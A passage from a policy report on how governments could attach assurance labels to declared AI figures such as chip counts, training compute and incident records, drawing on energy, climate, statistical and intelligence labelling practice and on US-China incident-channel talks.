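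First warnings can go unchecked, because skipping verification saves time. Gaps in staffing and company involvement are more damaging because they can delay the warning. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Harjani identified the absence of the private sector as another gap. Companies usually learn of an incident first, and if they take weeks to tell their own government, even a well-staffed channel will carry the news weeks late.

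Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing test methods would not let either government check the other's results, but it could make later checks easier by giving both the same criteria for reading a test score.

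After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's account of his remarks includes no means of checking this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The promise would be extremely hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer considered a target for ten minutes or approved a machine's choice in two seconds, and neither state is likely to open its command systems to the other.

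There appears to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If their officials want the incident channel to work, they could begin with a one-page form for first alerts, covering what happened, when, which systems are at risk, who reported it and whether anyone has checked.

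## How to label the assurance behind each declared figure

A first alert about an incident needs only a line on whether anyone has checked it. An annual declaration needs more, because different people will have checked its figures in different ways. The vouching government can give each figure an assurance label, which is a short note on who checked the figure, how, how deeply and when. Energy statisticians, climate officials and intelligence agencies have labelled single figures or judgements for years, and some of their labels have misled readers in ways that labels for AI figures could avoid.

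### One colour, several checks

The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) collects monthly oil and gas figures from governments and publishes them in two databases. Each figure has a coloured background that indicates how much confidence to place in it (Torikata, 2014, *What do colour codes indicate in the JODI WDB?*). Blue means that the figure is reasonably comparable with other data, yellow that users should read the notes first, white that nobody has assessed it, and purple that it is still being verified. International organisations, rather than the reporting countries, assign the colours.

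The organisations use very different tests, however. The International Energy Agency (IEA) handles gas data for the United States, Japan and most of western Europe. Under JODI's *Colour code assessment approach by IEA*, a figure is blue if it differs by less than 5% from the figure the same government files in a second monthly return about a month later. JODI's *Colour code assessment approach by Eurostat* sets the same 5% limit for five eastern European countries, and leaves a figure white if the second return has not arrived. Both tests catch hasty first estimates, but a government that sent the same false number twice would get blue.

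For its members' oil figures, the producers' organisation OPEC follows JODI's general guidelines but, according to JODI's *Colour code assessment approach by OPEC*, uses no secondary sources. It periodically compares the figures with annual data from the same governments. The lack of secondary sources is odd, because OPEC relies on them elsewhere. *OPEC Oil Production Data* (Mollet and Al Muhanna, 2018) points out that OPEC publishes production estimates from firms such as Argus Media because many member governments either keep their figures secret or issue numbers that analysts distrust.

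Outside estimates have gaps too. *OPEC Oil Production Data* describes domestic consumption as much harder to calculate than seaborne exports, which are fairly simple. Saudi power stations burn between 300,000 and 650,000 barrels of crude a day, depending on the season, and the official figure appears two months late.

China's and Russia's oil figures get a somewhat more independent check. Under JODI's *Colour code assessment approach by APEC*, the Asia-Pacific economic forum compares their monthly crude production with other sources until annual data are available, but does not rate their closing stocks.

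The Latin American energy organisation, OLADE, uses the weakest test. According to JODI's *Colour code assessment approach by OLADE*, a figure is marked green, meaning good, if it lies within one standard deviation of its own 12-month average. If monthly figures scatter in a bell curve, about a third will fall outside this range even if all of them are accurate. A country whose output grew steadily would always have its newest month marked yellow, which would make this a poor test for AI chips. A government that invented one number and repeated it every month would always get green. Some reported energy figures are that steady. The Carnegie Endowment describes how Saudi Arabia, year after year, announced additions to its oil reserves that almost exactly matched the oil it had pumped, so the total stayed the same.

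JODI also awards smiley faces for "completeness". A country earns one by filling in more than 90% of the relevant boxes on the form, which falls well short of showing that it left nothing out.

### Climate keys, statistical flags and confidence levels

Climate officials have thought harder about blanks. Under the reporting rules of the Paris Agreement, published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, a country that has no number for a source of emissions must enter one of these keys:

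| Key | Meaning | Equivalent in an AI declaration |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The activity does not occur in the country | The company trained no model this year |
| NE | Nobody has estimated the emissions, but the activity may occur | Nobody has searched the logs for incidents |
| NA | The activity occurs but does not emit this gas | The model is not of a type the test applies to |
| IE | Another line includes the emissions | The cloud provider's total includes these chips |
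| C | The number is confidential | The company's chip count is a trade secret |

The most useful distinction for AI is between NO (not occurring) and NE (not estimated). "No serious incident" can mean that someone looked and found nothing or that nobody looked, and a zero in a table would hide the difference. But the GHG Management Institute, which trains people to compile greenhouse gas inventories, warns that the keys are easy to confuse. NE is also ambiguous, because a country may use it both for a source it has roughly estimated and found too small to matter and for one it knows nothing about.

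Statistical offices flag numbers as well as blanks. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), part of an international standard for exchanging statistics, has a flag, V, for a value that the office has received from a respondent and not evaluated, which is almost exactly pass-through reporting. Another flag, U, marks a value known to have low reliability. The SDMX list for confidential data similarly distinguishes figures restricted for a known reason from those restricted for an unknown one.

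The list has two flaws that an AI label should avoid. First, users may assume that a figure with no flag is "normal", meaning that the office has enough confidence in it, so a forgotten flag can make a figure seem more reliable than it is. Second, the list mixes how someone produced a number ("estimated") with whether anyone checked it ("unvalidated"). A figure can be both, and a form with room for only one code would leave out the other.

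Intelligence agencies try to keep two such ideas apart, the likelihood of an event and analysts' confidence in the basis for their judgement. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees American intelligence agencies (ODNI), sets a scale for likelihood on which "likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts may also state their confidence, but not in the same sentence as the likelihood.

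The separation has worked badly in practice. An internal critique written around 2019 (National Intelligence University, 2024) found that the original rules had required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed on the criteria, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers were confused. The two scales can also conflict. In the critique's made-up example, analysts judge that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but they have "low confidence" in this judgement.

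An AI label carries the same risk if it doesn't separate how thorough the check was from how precise the result is. An assurer might examine a training run thoroughly and still estimate its size only to within 10%. The label would then need to show both a high level of assurance and a wide margin of error.

### What readers make of assurance reports

Readers are supposed to be able to tell from the wording of an auditor's report how thorough the check was. Researchers have tested whether they can, using sustainability reports, most of which get only limited assurance.

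*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Everyone read a fictional electronics company's statement about its water use and an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance, assigned at random. The company's reporting standards also varied, with some written for investors and others for a wider public. Participants rated on 11-point scales whether the statement was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

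The students were less confident in the statement when it had received only limited assurance, but they were still more confident than the auditors. With reasonable assurance, this gap disappeared. The result held under both kinds of reporting standards.

Real readers might do worse, because participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before continuing. The auditors' confidence is also only a benchmark, since nobody knows how often such statements are wrong.

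Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, studied 436 nonprofessional American investors. Some saw a separate assurance report on sustainability, and others saw one combined with the report on the financial accounts. The level of assurance made no difference to the judgements of investors who saw the combined report. Those who saw the separate report found the information more credible with limited assurance, the weaker level, than with reasonable assurance, and were willing to invest more. Dilla and colleagues suggest that slight changes in wording may make the weaker report seem stronger.

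The two experiments had different results on whether readers can rank the levels, but neither suggests that the standard wording is enough. A rival's intelligence analysts would know the terms better than the participants did, but ministers and journalists reading the same declaration might not. Every label should explain its level in a plain sentence, such as "An outside firm looked for problems in a small sample and found none." The strong levels need such a sentence as much as the weak ones, because readers can't judge how little a limited check involves unless they know what a deeper one would have included.

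### A label for AI figures

The label proposed here has nine fields. The table shows them filled in for the invented company with 100,000 accelerators, assuming its government charges companies a levy and chooses the audit firm. The table has four columns for the declaration's three items because "its largest training run took about 3.1 × 10^26 operations" combines two statements that need different checks.

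| Field | 100,000 accelerators | A run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations | This run was the largest | No serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | The company | The company's engineers | The company | The company's security team |
| Who checked | An audit firm chosen by the government | The same firm | Nobody | A government office |
| Who paid | All companies, through the levy | All companies, through the levy | Nobody | The government |
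| Procedures | Got delivery records from the supplier; counted the chips in 59 random racks | Read the machine logs for 5 of the 90 days | None | Read the incident log; asked other government agencies |
| Level | Independently verified attestation | Limited assurance | Pass-through reporting | Documentary review |
| Correctness or completeness | Correctness, for declared racks only | Correctness, for this run only | Completeness, not checked | Completeness, on paper only |
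| Date and expiry | 31 December 2026; expires 30 June 2027 | Checked January 2027; no expiry while the logs survive | Stated 20 January 2027; valid until someone accounts for the other chip time | Logs searched to 30 November 2026; expires 31 March 2027 |
| Margin of error | Check likely to detect an error of 5,000 chips | 3.0 to 3.3 × 10^26 | Unknown; the chips had time for another 9.5 × 10^26 | Unknown; nobody tested the monitoring |
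| What was withheld | Site addresses, from the rival | Model design and data, from the rival | Use of the chips on the other 275 days, from everyone | Customers' names, from the rival |

The expiry dates differ because the figures become unreliable for different reasons. Chips move, so a chip count goes out of date within months. A finished training run does not change, so its figure remains valid as long as the company keeps the logs for rechecking. A later search of old logs can overturn an incident report. OpenAI found the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal in such a search. The label for "no serious incident" should therefore give the last date the search covered. In this example, the search did not cover December.

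The field for correctness or completeness does the same job as the IAEA's separate conclusions on declared nuclear material and all nuclear material.

The last field has to show who the company or government withheld information from. The check is not weakened if the audit firm saw the model's design and only the rival did not, but if the company refused the firm's request for the design, the check is weaker and the firm might have to lower its conclusion.

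### Three rules for using it

Each figure gets its own label, and the declaration as a whole gets none. If a government labelled the invented declaration "independently verified" because an audit firm had counted the chips, readers would assume the incident record had been verified too, when an official had only read about it. Separate labels take more work, but most of the information needed is already in the assurer's files.

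The labels must also distinguish a figure that nobody has checked from one that somebody checked without reaching an answer. JODI uses separate colours, white and purple, for this reason. "Checked and unresolved" applies when the assurer found a contradiction that nobody could explain, as with many of the transfer discrepancies in the chemical trade, or asked for evidence and did not get it.

The distinction between "not checked" and "checked and unresolved" matters to the recipient. Suppose that a check leaves 5% of true figures and 40% of false ones unresolved, and that the recipient's analysts are initially 50% confident that a figure is true. Their confidence should stay at 50% if the figure is labeled "not checked", but fall to 11% (0.05 ÷ 0.45) if it is labeled "checked and unresolved". A government that merged the two categories could hide an unresolved check among figures it had never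 examined.

The third rule concerns totals. A total should show what share of it received each level of checking, and should take the lowest of those levels as its own. Suppose that a government declares 1 million accelerators for the whole country, of which assurers have verified 60%, officials have reviewed the paperwork for 30%, and the government has passed on the remaining 10% unchecked. The label would read:

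> 1,000,000 accelerators. Level: pass-through reporting. Of the total, 60% independently verified, 30% documentary review, 10% pass-through.

Even when a government has verified most of the chips, the unchecked part can account for most of the error. The margins below are invented examples of how far the true number might exceed the declared one.

| Part of the total | Declared chips | Possible understatement | Possible extra chips |
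|---|---|---|---|
| Independently verified | 600,000 | 2% | 12,000 |
| Documentary review | 300,000 | 15% | 45,000 |
| Pass-through reporting | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 15.7% | 157,000 |

The unchecked tenth of the total accounts for almost two-thirds of the possible error. The 10% share is also unreliable, because it depends on the unchecked figure. If the companies behind that figure really had 200,000 chips, and the other figures were right, the unchecked part would be 18% of the true total.

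An average grade would hide this. In the illustrative figures, a rival that starts out 50% confident and trusts the assurer's report ends up 91% confident in a verified figure, 53% in a reviewed one and 50% in an unchecked one. The average weighted by share is about 76%, but the chance that all three parts are true is only 24% (0.91 × 0.53 × 0.50), assuming their errors are independent.

The shares keep the total useful despite its low label. If the two states had agreed to consult when either passed 1.2 million chips, the rival could see that even the worst case in the table stays below that number. This holds only for the companies the government counted, because the percentages on the label don't cover companies missing from the list. The government can also declare the 600,000 verified chips as a separate figure with a much higher label.

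Tiny companies could still reduce every total to the lowest assurance level. Governments could avoid this by adapting a UNFCCC rule. It lets a country skip estimating a source if its likely emissions are below both 0.05% of the national total and 500 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, provided that all such sources together stay below 0.1% of the national total. If the same percentages applied to a total of 1 million chips, a government could ignore the assurance level of any company with fewer than 500 chips, provided that these companies had fewer than 1,000 between them.

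### Reasons to mislabel

A government that wants its figures believed will be tempted to overstate the level of assurance behind them. It might describe an official's reading of some invoices as limited assurance, and many readers would not notice. The field for procedures is the best protection because the meaning of "limited assurance" is open to argument, while a false statement that an audit firm counted the chips in 59 racks is plainly a lie. The assurer should also sign the label so that a ministry can't strengthen the wording on its own.

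A less obvious temptation is for governments to understate how much they have checked. If a figure later proves false, a government that vouched for it looks incompetent or complicit, while one that "only forwarded" it can blame the company. Officials might therefore label everything as pass-through, much as intelligence analysts seem to have settled on "moderate" confidence. Slight understatement does little harm, but a government could also check a figure, find a problem and then write "not checked". The form should ask whether any part of the government has examined the figure, and a named official should sign the answer. This won't stop a government determined to lie, but it creates a specific statement that a whistleblower or leaked document could later contradict.

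A more serious objection is that honest labels reveal what a government can't see at home. If every label on incidents reads "not checked", both the rival and the companies learn that the government doesn't monitor the companies' internal models. The United States and the European Union would lose little, because anyone can already read in their reporting laws that no check is required. China publishes less about how its regulators work, so it would reveal more. The two sides could limit the damage by exchanging labels confidentially and by letting a government withhold the details of a procedure, but not the level of assurance.

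Climate negotiators faced a similar problem with poorer countries that lacked the staff to estimate all their emissions. UNFCCC's *Draft CMA decision on methodological issues under the Paris Agreement* (2021) added another notation key, FX, for developing countries that need flexibility because of limited capacity. Officials are probably more willing to admit a gap if the form gives them an accepted way to do so.

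A government that is candid about weak assurance may also lose trust. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people in Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive would die. Some also read that the evidence behind it was of high, low or uncertain quality, while a control group read nothing about quality. People who saw a "low" or "uncertain" rating generally trusted the estimate less than the control group did and were less inclined to base decisions on it. A "high" rating made little difference compared with no rating. Explaining why the evidence was weak did not change the pattern.

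If rival states react like this, a government gains almost nothing by labelling its good figures and loses something by labelling its poor ones, so it does best to leave all the labels off. But the effects were fairly small, and the participants were members of the public who had no training in weighing sources and no reason to suspect that a missing label meant anything. Analysts who knew that every figure was supposed to have a label would treat a missing one as a sign of the lowest level. The form should make that the default, which is the opposite of SDMX's default.

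Some loss of trust is also appropriate, because the label corrects a rival's mistake of treating an unchecked figure as verified. Labeling is unfair if only one government does it, because its figures will look worse than its rival's unlabeled ones. The two governments should therefore agree on the label fields before the first exchange and apply them to both declarations.

### Who could check the labels

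Checking a label is much easier than checking the figure behind it, because it only requires finding out whether the assurer did the work described. The assurer's files should show this without another visit to a data centre. The recipient state can start by asking the assurer directly, if the agreement allows this. The company is a second, weaker safeguard, because it knows whether anyone came to count its chips but has little reason to complain about a label that overstates the assurance behind its figure.

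The two states could also set up a small joint office to re-examine randomly chosen labels. If their declarations contained 200 labels and 10 of them overstated the level, the office would have to examine 52 labels, according to the IAEA's sampling formula, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10. A few auditors could probably do that in a year. The office would need staff from both countries, or from countries that neither controls. JODI's arrangement is less reassuring on this point because OPEC assigns colours to the figures of its own member governments.

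Nobody outside the vouching government can easily detect an understated level. If an audit firm had to file every report with the joint office, the office could see that a report existed, but it could not know about a check that a ministry had carried out in secret.

### Which labels today's channels would support

No existing channel between governments carries labels of this kind, but current reporting duties would support the following ones if a government wanted to add them.

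| Source of the figure | Chips | Training compute | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No duty to report a total | No duty in California's law to report the amount | Pass-through reporting, from state laws |
| European Union | No duty to report a total | Pass-through reporting; documentary review if officials request the documents and check them | Pass-through reporting |
| China | No clear public duty | No clear public duty | Pass-through reporting, mainly on illegal content and misuse |

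The auditors promised under the White House accord are to assess safety controls, so their work would not raise any of these levels. Illinois's yearly audits cover compliance with the law, so they would not raise the levels either.

A message sent through the new channel between Washington and Beijing would at first be labeled pass-through reporting, and even that label would be incomplete until the two sides agreed on what counts as an incident.

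The European Commission could improve a label fastest because it can already request the documentation behind a company's training figure. Checking that documentation would take a few weeks of reading and arithmetic, and would move the figure from pass-through reporting to documentary review.
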